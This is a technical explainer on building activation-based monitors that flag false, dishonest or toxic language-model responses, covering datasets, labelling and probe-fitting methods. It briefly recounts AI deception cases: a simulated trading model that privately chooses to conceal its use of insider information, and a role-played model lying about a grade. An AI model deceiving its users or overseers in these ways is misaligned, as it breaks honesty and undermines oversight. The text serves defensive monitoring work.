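# Detecting Untruthful and Toxic Language Model Responses from Internal Concept Representations

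## What a concept monitor reads and how it is scored

A concept monitor is a small program that runs alongside a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and flags responses that are probably false, dishonest or abusive. It reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. A concept here is any property of a text that people can label, such as truth, politeness or hatefulness.

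This section distinguishes factual errors, lies and toxic responses. A factual error, often called a hallucination, is a false or unsupported claim, regardless of what the model internally represents as true. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model internally represents as true. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts a clear case from a simulation, in which a model acting as a stock trader wrote in its private working notes that it was best to cite market analysis and not admit to having used insider information. Anyone can check a factual claim against a reference book, but showing that a response is a lie also requires evidence of what the model represented as true, which is much harder to get. A toxic response is one that a dataset's annotators labelled abusive, hateful or harmful under that dataset's definition.

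### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the whole sequence and computes a new sequence of the same size, mixing information from earlier tokens into later ones as it does so. After the last layer a readout step turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write this as

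A₁ = E(X), A_ℓ = B_ℓ(A_ℓ₋₁) for ℓ = 2, …, L, output = R(A_L)

where X is the sequence of tokens, E the step that makes them into vectors, B_ℓ the ℓ-th layer and R the readout. Each A_ℓ is a grid with one row per token. An activation is one row of one grid: the numbers for one token at one layer.

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and represents each token at each layer as an activation, a vector of 2,560 numbers, according to *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026). A 200-token response therefore produces 6,800 activations, or about 17 million numbers, and a monitor discards nearly all of them. It most often keeps only the last token's activation at a single layer. A token's activation can reflect the tokens before it but not those after it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire text.

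The best layer to keep is less obvious. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) reasoned that the early layers mostly process low-level features of the input and the last layer mostly helps choose the next word, so they tried five layers from the middle of the network to the end. The best layer differed between the two models they used. For the same model, it also differed between statements they had supplied and statements the model had written, and they said they had no good explanation.

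A concept monitor needs access to a model's internal activations. The company that runs a closed commercial model has this access, but outsiders do not. For this reason, Beaglehole's team could not test its method on systems such as Claude, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. An outsider can instead feed the finished text to a second, open model and read that model's activations. Beaglehole and colleagues did this in some of their tests, using activations from Llama and Gemma models to judge responses, many of which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Such a monitor can catch factual errors and abuse, but it cannot detect a lie in the strict sense because it has no access to what the original model represented as true.

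### From activation to flag

To build a monitor, one starts from labelled examples. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes a set of 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things. Record one activation for each prompt, and each prompt becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the two groups lie apart, there is a vector along which they differ, and that vector is the concept direction. The score of a new text is a weighted sum of the numbers in its activation a:

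score = w · a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k + b

Here w is the concept direction and b is a constant. All points with the same score lie on a flat surface, so this kind of classifier can only divide the space with a flat boundary.

Whether flat boundaries are enough is an empirical question. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts are encoded this way, from a strong form, that all of them are, and find much better support for the weak form. When examples with a concept form a clump surrounded by examples without it, a flat boundary can't separate them. Separating them takes a concept surface, which is a curved boundary in the same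 space. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network to learn this kind of boundary. Beaglehole and colleagues used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a classifier that repeatedly learns which input directions matter most to its own predictions. A probe is any small classifier trained on activations, whether its boundary is flat or curved.

A monitor is a probe in use, with a threshold and an action that follows a flag, such as deleting the response, marking it as doubtful or sending it to a person. Azaria and Mitchell's probe gives a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means "probably true", so a monitor built on it would flag low scores. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03, "The sun protects Earth from heat" 0.38 and "The world is round and rotates" 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 sorts these correctly, but it also flags "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which Azaria and Mitchell count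 as true and which scored 0.05, apparently because "basketeer" is so rare. A threshold of 0.7 would also flag the sentence about the round world.

The main alternative to a monitor is a judge, a language model prompted or trained to classify a text without access to the activations of the model that wrote it. A judge can classify text from any source, including closed models, but each check requires running a second language model. A probe adds only a little arithmetic, because it uses activations already computed by the model that wrote the text.

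### Reading a vector and steering with it

Concept vectors have a second use, and much of the literature mixes the two. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call them representation reading and representation control. To read, one multiplies the vector with an activation, as above, and leaves the activation alone. To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector v to the activations while the model is generating:

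a′ = a + εv

A concept monitor only reads a model's internal representations, so it does not change the response. Altering those representations can, as when Zou and colleagues subtracted an honesty vector and a model that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States.

Success at detecting a concept is weak evidence of success at steering the model, and vice versa. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how good the outcome of a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary to labelled examples, classified new cases most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing it hardly changed what the model wrote. Subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other gave the best results overall. Beaglehole and colleagues give a geometric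 reason why a direction can do well at one use and poorly at the other. When two clusters of activations are long and thin, the direction that moves one onto the other can differ from the direction that best separates them.

Zou and colleagues put more trust in reading methods that find directions that can also steer the model, because steering is causal evidence. That is sensible for testing whether the model uses a direction, but a monitor only needs a direction that correlates with bad responses, provided that the correlation holds on text unlike the training examples.

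### Counting the flags

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks 1,000 responses of which 100 are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad responses that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad (80 of 125, or 64%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. Accuracy is the share of all responses sorted correctly (935 of 1,000, or 93.5%), which is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the 90% that a monitor would get by never flagging anything.

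Precision and F1 depend on how common bad responses are. If the same monitor checks 10,000 responses of which 100 are bad, it still catches 80 of them and still flags 5% of the acceptable ones, which is now 495 responses. Precision drops to 14% and F1 to 0.24. Benchmarks often make half their examples bad, and flagging every response then gives an F1 of 0.67, so a reported F1 of 0.65 is not evidence that a monitor works well.

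All of these figures also depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. If high scores mean "probably bad", AUROC is the probability that a random bad response scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three bad responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two good ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the bad response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

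Azaria and Mitchell's results show why it is useful to report both AUROC and accuracy. Their best probe ranked 245 statements written by OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76. But its accuracy was only 64% at a threshold of 0.5, which was too low. The probe labeled about 70% of the statements true, when slightly under half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the statements to choose a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

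### Where the idea came from

The early work asked whether activations carry usable information about truth at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find it without any labels, on the ground that people may one day be unable to check what models tell them. They turned each yes-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and recorded the activation for each. From every activation they subtracted the average of its group, so that the mere presence of the word "Yes" or "No" would not give the answer away. Then they looked for a direction that assigns the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true such that the following sum is small:

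[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes the trivial solution of giving every statement 0.5.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, after correcting for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. When the authors put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy held steady. This looks like a model giving wrong answers while representing the right ones internally, but correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may be the cause. The method also cannot determine which side of the direction it finds means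 "true", and the authors scored it by whichever choice gave higher accuracy. They did not test it on lying because they knew of no suitable set-up.

Azaria and Mitchell returned to labeled data, compiling 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. At the best layer it reached 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Asking OPT itself whether the statements were true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%, barely better than chance. The labels recorded whether statements were factually true, so the experiment concerned factual errors rather than lies, despite the paper's title.

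Their probe is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026) applies it to multiple-choice questions and chooses the layer by AUROC on held-out data. Researchers dispute what the probe detects. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested it on altered versions of the statements and concluded that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness.

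Zou and colleagues tested something closer to lying. They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, prefixed them with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and extracted the direction along which the activations differed. This direction separated the two conditions in over 90% of held-out examples. Since the statements were the same in both conditions, the direction could not depend on their wording, but it may well have encoded the instruction. So they also tested it without the instruction, on a model playing a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must report his own grade. The dishonesty score rose when the model claimed a B+ instead of a D-. It also rose in the honest answer, when the model mentioned and dismissed the temptation to lie. They demonstrated this on a few conversations and left a full evaluation to others.

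It is still unclear whether a probe does better than a good reader. In a discouraging result from Azaria and Mitchell, GPT-4 correctly labeled 84.4% of OPT's statements as true or false, well above their probe's accuracy. But GPT-4 was a far stronger model than OPT and may simply have stored more of the relevant facts.

Beaglehole and colleagues claim the reverse. They released a preprint in February 2025 and published the paper in *Science* on February 19, 2026, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. They trained probes at every layer, combined them, and reported in the preprint that detection from activations is "mostly better than the judgment of far more powerful models, such as GPT-4o", even when the activations come from an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o was given only a prompt, while the probes were trained on labelled examples, which for most of the tests came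 from the same benchmark. The claim to be tested is that such monitors are more accurate than models that judge the output, and it has to hold separately for factual errors, lies and toxic responses.

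## Choosing and labelling the examples

The examples and their labels determine what a probe detects. The fitting procedure receives only activations and labels, 1 for bad and 0 for acceptable, so it uses any difference between the two groups that predicts the labels. If every toxic example came from an internet forum and every harmless one from an encyclopedia, a probe that recognized forum posts would score perfectly on those examples but miss abuse in formal prose.

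Beaglehole and colleagues tested their probes on six public datasets: HaluEval, FAVA and HaluEval-Wild for hallucinations, ToxicChat and AgentHarm for harmful content, and TruthGen for truthfulness. The labels differ greatly in meaning, in ways these categories don't show. In three of the six datasets, the labels apply to the user's request rather than to a response.

### False, unsupported or dishonest

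A builder first has to decide what counts as an untruthful response. In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) defined a hallucination broadly, as any statement that is false or that nothing on the web supports. "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world" counted because it is an opinion, and "When free, Messi enjoys singing songs for his family" counted because no source confirms or contradicts it. They collected 600 responses from ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2 to 200 information-seeking requests, and twenty students marked the errors phrase by phrase. Later papers also call this data FAVA, which is strictly the name of the error detector that Mishra, Asai and colleagues built.

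Under this definition, 59.8% of ChatGPT's responses and 70.2% of the smaller Llama model's contained at least one hallucination. Beaglehole and colleagues reduced the labels to whether a text contains any hallucination. A perfect monitor for that label would flag most of these models' responses without showing which phrase contained the hallucination, so it would be a poor basis for deleting responses. Someone who only wants to catch false claims should remove opinions and unverifiable remarks from the bad examples before training.

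None of the six datasets has labels for lies. Beaglehole and colleagues list TruthGen under "dishonest content", but its labels record whether a statement is factually true. Examples of lies have to come from elsewhere, such as test models whose beliefs researchers have verified.

Human labels are also noisy, and published agreement figures can be misleading. Pairs of Mishra's students agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error. ToxicChat reports a much higher 96.1% agreement on a trial set, but only 7.2% of those messages were toxic. Two people who each labelled a random 7.2% of the messages toxic would agree on about 87% of them.

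### Requests and responses

It matters what the label is attached to, and in *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) it is attached to users' messages. The team sampled messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. A moderation tool called Perspective API scored the messages first, and the team accepted 4,668 low-scoring ones as harmless without reading them. Four of the researchers read the rest and labelled them as toxic or not. On the trial set this shortcut missed one toxic message in 48. The finished dataset has 10,166 messages, of which 7.1% are toxic, including some "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules.

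ToxicChat's toxicity label describes what the user wrote, so an example with an abusive request counts as toxic even if Vicuna politely refused. Pairing that label with the activation at the end of the refusal trains the probe to flag good behaviour.

Such a probe could still score well, because a reply contains clues about the request. Lin and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier to predict the label from Vicuna's reply alone, and it reached an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.72 for a classifier given the user's message. They had expected replies to help partly because an apology suggests that the request was toxic. So a good F1 on ToxicChat is not evidence that a probe detects toxic replies, even if the activations were recorded during the reply.

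*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) has the same limitation. It contains 110 handwritten malicious tasks for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search and email, and a harmless version of each task on the same topic. One malicious task is to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. Its harmless version is to find the UK's official consular website and report a lost passport. The label "harmful" or "harmless" describes the task, and the agent's actions are scored separately against a list of checks, such as whether it emailed the right address. A probe that sorts the tasks perfectly may therefore be unable to distinguish an agent that orders the fake passport from one that declines.

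The mismatch is greatest with *HaluEval-Wild*, which contains requests likely to produce hallucinations, although its name suggests a collection of hallucinations. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) searched about 100,000 shared ChatGPT conversations for such requests. They started with requests that had drawn replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", trained a classifier to find similar ones, and had GPT-4 sort the results into five types. These include requests for information the model cannot have and requests for images or sound. They checked the types by hand, kept only requests on which Alpaca, a weak early chatbot, hallucinated, and stopped at 100 per type.

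Beaglehole and colleagues used 600 of these requests and trained probes to predict, from the request alone, which of six types each belonged to. The sixth is probably the "Other Types" group, which Zhu and colleagues released but left out of their own evaluation. Zhu and colleagues did test responses, using GPT-4 to compare each one to a reference answer. On requests for images or sound, GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated 9% of the time and Alpaca 99%. The type of request therefore doesn't determine whether the response is false, so a high score at classifying requests doesn't show that the probes can monitor responses.

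Request monitors have their uses, since they can stop a conversation before the model has written anything. But a builder who wants to monitor responses needs examples in which the request and the response vary separately. An experiment by von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, shows how to make them. They took toxic and harmless requests from ToxicChat and had another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write two replies to each, one complying and one refusing. They then labelled the replies by rule:

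| | Model complies | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic request | Inappropriate | Appropriate |
| Harmless request | Appropriate | Inappropriate |

Half of the replies to toxic requests are appropriate, and so are half of the refusals. A probe that detects only toxic requests, or only refusals, is therefore 50% accurate at identifying appropriate replies. Logistic regression on the activations of Llama 2's later layers reached about 90%, so the activations encode the combination of whether the request is toxic and whether the reply is a refusal.

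An inappropriate reply is not always toxic. One of the inappropriate replies refuses to discuss how far AI has progressed, which is unhelpful but not abusive. For a toxicity monitor, it makes more sense to treat only compliance with a toxic request as bad and the other three groups as acceptable. Someone should also read the replies, because a rule can mislabel them. For example, a model could comply with the toxic request "Can you write some communist propaganda?" without writing anything that most annotators would call abusive.

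### Who wrote the text

*HaluEval* does label responses, but most of its false ones pose a different problem, because ChatGPT was told to write them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built 30,000 of the 35,000 examples from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and summarization. They gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and some background text, and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer. ChatGPT did this under two versions of the instructions and then chose the more convincing result. For a question about the party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is "Conservative" and ChatGPT's false one is "Labour Party".

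The right answers come from the older datasets and the false ones from ChatGPT, so a probe can separate them by recognizing ChatGPT's style. It may also use length, because the instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one. Beaglehole and colleagues' probes classified the question-answering examples with about 94% accuracy, and an unknown part of that accuracy could come from these shortcuts.

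The remaining 5,000 examples avoid this problem because ChatGPT wrote both the good and the bad ones while trying to be helpful. Li and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 52,000 requests and kept the requests where the answers differed most, since answers often differ when ChatGPT hallucinates. Three people labelled each response, and a majority found hallucinations in 977 of them (19.5%). This rate applies to requests chosen for being difficult, not to ordinary use.

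Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) created the statements that Beaglehole and colleagues call TruthGen for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini for lists of true and false statements of roughly equal length (Beaglehole and colleagues name the generators as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), grouped the results into 2,000 clusters by meaning, and took one true and one false statement from each. In a manual check of several hundred, 90–95% were judged objectively true or false, and some of the rest were matters of opinion. The statements stand alone, so a probe trained on them has seen no conversations.

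Here the same models wrote both lists in answer to the same prompt, which removes HaluEval's most obvious shortcut, but some differences in style seem to have remained. Fulay and colleagues found that models trained to prefer true statements also preferred left-leaning political ones. To test whether style could explain this, they trained a simpler model that only counts sequences of one to three words. When trained on the TruthGen statements, it also preferred left-leaning statements, and they concluded that stylistic artifacts, such as negation words, were the most likely cause for that dataset. If "not" is more common in false statements, a model can learn to give lower scores to statements that contain it. They did not report how well the word counts separate true statements from false ones, so the size of the shortcut is unknown.

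Another approach is to insert errors into correct text. To train their detector, Mishra and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite Wikipedia passages in various genres, and then had ChatGPT or GPT-4 insert errors one type at a time. The correct and altered versions share a topic and most of their words. The inserted data is less realistic, because its six types of error are about equally common, while in real responses a single type, a wrong name, date or other entity, makes up 48.3% of the errors.

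| Data | What the label describes | Who wrote the text | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, 30,000 examples | Response | Older datasets (right), ChatGPT (false) | The instruction to ChatGPT |
| HaluEval, 5,000 examples | Response | ChatGPT | Three people |
| FAVA, 600 responses | Phrases in a response | ChatGPT and Llama 2 | Two students |
| HaluEval-Wild | Request | ChatGPT users | GPT-4, with a check by hand |
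| TruthGen | Standalone statement | GPT-4 and Gemini | The list it appeared in |
| ToxicChat | Request | Vicuna users | Researchers, after an automatic filter |
| AgentHarm | Request | Researchers | The researchers who wrote it |

None of this text came from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that Beaglehole and colleagues probed. A monitor in use reads activations from a model that is writing its own responses. This difference can matter, because Azaria and Mitchell had to reset their probe's threshold when they moved from supplied statements to ones the model wrote. The safest training examples are the monitored model's own responses to realistic requests, labelled afterwards by people.

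Labelling may cost less than it sounds. Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 per annotation, and each annotation took about ten minutes. Beaglehole and colleagues say their method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. At those rates, having two annotators label each of 64 responses would cost about $450 and take about 21 hours of annotator time. Sixty-four responses are enough to try an idea, but a trustworthy test set has to be larger, particularly if bad responses are rare.

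### Contrasting instructions and unpaired text

Builders who lack labelled responses can use contrasting instructions instead, as Zou and colleagues did for honesty. Beaglehole and colleagues used the same method to collect examples for steering a model towards dishonesty. Each prompt starts with "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same instruction with "untruthful" in place of "honest", followed by the beginning of a true statement.

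The risk that a probe learns the instruction matters more for a monitor than for steering, because a model that lies to its users has usually not been told to lie. This risk is greater with Beaglehole and colleagues' steering examples for hallucination. Their prompt tells the model either to complete the answer with correct information or to make one up, so the instruction alone reveals the label. This is tolerable for steering because one can check whether the output changes, but a monitor trained on such examples could get an excellent test score and still produce no useful flags.

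A partial remedy is to generate responses under the two instructions, delete the instructions, and record activations while the model reads only the request and the response. The probe then cannot detect the instruction text, but the activations are no longer those that produced the response, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to catch lies.

The other option is to collect labelled text without pairing it. To separate two people called Newton, Beaglehole and colleagues took sentences from the Wikipedia articles on Isaac Newton and on Cam Newton, an American football player. They put the same question before every sentence ("Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?") and labelled each sentence by its article. No sentence needs a counterpart, so this works with material such as logs of real conversations. The two articles differ in many ways, from century to vocabulary, but this does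 no harm when the concept to be detected is the topic itself. If the true statements in a collection were about physics and the false ones about football, the same procedure would produce a detector of the topic instead of truthfulness.

Builders of unpaired collections may also be tempted to choose easy examples. For humour, creativity and quality, von Rütte and colleagues used conversations that volunteers had rated and kept those with the most extreme ratings. Accuracy on such examples will be higher than on ordinary responses, many of which would be rated near the middle.

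### Checks before training

The easiest check is to compare the two groups. If bad responses are longer on average, or one topic supplies most of them, the builder can discard examples until the groups match. Choosing one true and one false statement per cluster, as Fulay's team did, balances topics. But matching by topic alone leaves many other cues. For example, AgentHarm has two passport tasks, and only the malicious one mentions the dark web.

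When the data is split into training and test sets, all versions of the same example must stay in the same set. AgentHarm's 440 tasks consist of 110 originals in four versions each, with more or less detail and with or without a hint, so a random split would put near-copies of training tasks into the test set. The right and false answers to a HaluEval question belong together for the same reason.

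Holding out an entire source is better still, because a detector then can't raise its score by learning quirks specific to one generator or website. Lin and colleagues found that, on ToxicChat's test half, a text classifier trained on ToxicChat reached an F1 of 0.72, while the same kind of classifier trained on six other toxicity datasets combined reached 0.43. Beaglehole and colleagues tested on a new source by applying directions learned from HaluEval's question-answering examples to the 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses.

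Finally, a text-only baseline measures how much the words give away without any activations. The word-counting model that Fulay and colleagues used, called naive Bayes, is enough for a first look. It scores a text x as

score(x) = log [P(bad) / P(good)] + Σ n_g(x) · log [P(g | bad) / P(g | good)]

where g runs over all sequences of one to three words, n_g(x) is how often g occurs in the text, and P(g | bad) is how common g is among the bad training examples. If "is not a" is twice as common in false statements as in true ones, each occurrence adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A probe with 94% accuracy is impressive if word counts get 55% and much less so if they get 90%.

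For toxicity, a high baseline score is partly legitimate, because slurs are evidence of abuse. A low score doesn't rule out stylistic differences between the classes, since a language model's activations can encode style that three-word sequences miss, so it is worth fine-tuning a small text classifier as well. Hiding part of each example is a more precise test. Without the question about the Royal Spa Centre, nobody can tell whether "Labour Party" is right. If a classifier trained on only the short answers beats 50% on a balanced set, it must be using something other than their truth.

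## Fitting a concept direction

Once each example has a label and one recorded activation, a builder can fit a concept direction in several ways. Every method here produces a monitor that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but the methods choose the weights differently.

### Difference in means

The simplest method averages the activations of the bad examples, averages those of the acceptable ones, and subtracts:

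w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean of the bad examples and μ⁻ the mean of the acceptable ones. A natural first threshold is the score of their midpoint, w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, with a toxic mean of (4, 3) and a clean mean of (1, 1). The direction is the difference between the means, (3, 2). The midpoint is (2.5, 2), so the threshold is 3 × 2.5 + 2 × 2 = 11.5. The monitor flags a new text with activation (3, 2), which scores 13, and passes one with activation (3, 1), which scores 11.

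Suppose the second number tracks informal style, and the toxic examples happened to be more casual than the clean ones. A harmless, chatty message at (2, 3) scores 12, so the monitor wrongly flags it. The builder can fix this by adding casual clean texts until the clean mean is (1, 3). The direction then becomes (3, 0) and the threshold 7.5, and the chatty message scores 6, below the threshold.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the same remedy for truth, training on both statements and their negations. For statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to the text was 0.85, so a direction fitted to these statements alone might track predictability rather than truth. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of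 Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. Training on both versions improved accuracy on other datasets.

The resulting directions do not depend only on wording. Marks and Tegmark fitted a difference in means to statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts, then tested it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The direction was 97% accurate on both the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier that uses only short word sequences on the same number comparisons, and it was 49% accurate on the Spanish statements. All of these statements are short and uncontroversial, though, which chatbot responses often aren't.

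Difference in means works best when the two groups are round clouds of equal size, meaning that activations vary equally in every direction around each mean. If style varies a lot within both groups, the second number is noisy and should get less weight. Linear discriminant analysis makes this correction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their own group's mean. If the first number has a variance of 1, the second a variance of 4, and they vary independently, the original direction (3, 2) becomes (3, 0.5) and the midpoint threshold 8.5. The chatty message at (2, 3) now scores 7.5 and passes, even without new examples. But the text at (3, 1), which passed before, scores 9.5 and gets a flag.

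Marks and Tegmark applied the correction only when they tested on statements from the training dataset, since another dataset may vary in different ways. Σ is also hard to estimate. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred examples cannot determine them.

### Linear artificial tomography

Linear artificial tomography (LAT), from Zou and colleagues, can find a direction without labels. The builder puts each text into a template that asks about the amount of the concept in it, and records the activation at the template's last token. The next step is to pair the texts and subtract one activation from the other, giving a set of differences d₁, d₂, and so on. The concept direction is their first principal component, the unit vector v along which they vary most. If the order of subtraction alternates so that the differences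 average about zero, v is the unit vector that maximizes

Σ (v · dᵢ)²

The vectors v and −v fit equally well, so the calculation doesn't determine which one points toward "toxic". Zou and colleagues used labels to choose the sign and the layer. They found that 5 to 128 texts were typically enough.

LAT assumes that the concept is the largest difference between the two texts in a pair. This is reasonable if the texts are otherwise alike, and Zou and colleagues got better results from such pairs. With random pairs, LAT finds the direction along which the texts vary most. In the two-number example with variances of 1 and 4 and equally many toxic and clean texts, random pairing gives a direction of about (1, 1.7). This direction puts more weight on style than on the number that separates the groups better.

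LAT has performed poorly in later tests. When von Rütte and colleagues compared it with difference in means and logistic regression, it was the least accurate detector, and it got worse as they gave it more tokens from each text. However, they left out the template, which Zou and colleagues considered important. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) kept a question about the concept and used GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the Llama 2 models Zou and colleagues had studied. LAT still did no better than GPT-4o's own yes-or-no answer. Restricting the pairs to one example from each class, which uses the labels, helped little or not at all. If labels are available, there is little reason to use LAT for detection.

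### Ridge and logistic regression

Ridge regression treats the label as a number to predict. It chooses w and b to minimize

Σ (w · aᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where aᵢ is the activation of example i, yᵢ is its label, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples could fit the labels perfectly by exploiting accidents of the training set.

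With labels of 0 and 1, ridge regression is closely related to difference in means. Its direction is proportional to (S + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where S is Σ multiplied by the number of examples and I is the identity matrix. When λ is tiny, this is the direction from linear discriminant analysis. As λ grows, the variation measured in the training data has less effect, and the direction approaches the difference in means.

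Ridge regression also accepts graded labels, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 10. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) points out that difference in means and LAT don't readily do so. However, ridge regression penalizes scores that overshoot the label, even when the example is classified correctly. If toxic texts are labeled 1, a blatantly abusive text that scores 3 has a squared error of 4, while a toxic text that the probe misses with a score of 0 has a squared error of only 1. A few extreme examples can therefore make the decision boundary less accurate.

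Logistic regression avoids this by turning the score into a probability:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · aᵢ + b))

It then minimizes the following loss, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sets out for a probe on the last token:

−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

A toxic text with a score of 3 gets a probability of 0.95 and adds only 0.05 to the sum, while one with a score of −3 adds 3.05. Borderline and misclassified examples therefore influence the boundary most.

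The fit needs the penalty α‖w‖² to stop the weights from growing without limit. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can often separate the training examples perfectly, and doubling all the weights then makes every prediction more confident and the loss smaller. *RAPTOR* (2026) sets α separately for each model, layer and concept, using held-out examples. It also rescales each coordinate to the same spread, so that a few coordinates with large values don't dominate. The rescaling has to use only training examples, because otherwise information about the held-out examples leaks into the fit.

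Marks and Tegmark object that logistic regression can miss the concept's own direction. If the directions for truth and some unrelated property are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts the boundary to cancel the unrelated property. This tilt improves detection on similar text but can hurt it on text where the property behaves differently. In their transfer tests, the objection mattered little for accuracy. Difference in means did worse than logistic regression on the 7B version of Llama 2 and about equally well on the larger versions. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found logistic regression among the most accurate probes on true and false statements, and difference in means reasonably good.

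All these methods fail if only a curved boundary separates the classes. The RFM in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) fits such a boundary by repeatedly running a version of ridge regression.

### Which token to read

Marks and Tegmark tested which tokens influence a model's judgement of a statement. They gave Llama 2 13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to complete "This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer shifted towards "TRUE". The influential positions were the city name, the statement's last word, its full stop and the end of the prompt. The full stop was a better position for reading activations than the last word, because activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word. For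 example, statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true.

The main alternative is to read every token, which means giving each token the label of its whole text, training on all of them, and later combining the token scores into one. Von Rütte and colleagues did this with the first 16 tokens of each reply, which gave logistic regression its best average accuracy. Many replies start with "Sorry" or "Sure", so the opening tokens are useful for detecting refusals, but they are much less useful for detecting a wrong date that comes 150 tokens later.

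The method of combining tokens also matters. When the score is a weighted sum of activations, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the token scores. A five-token insult in a 200-token response then gets only 2.5% of the weight. Taking the highest token score would avoid diluting the insult, but a single odd token can then trigger a flag. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging activations after scaling them to equal length worked much worse than reading the last token. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens also hurt performance.

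### Which layer to read

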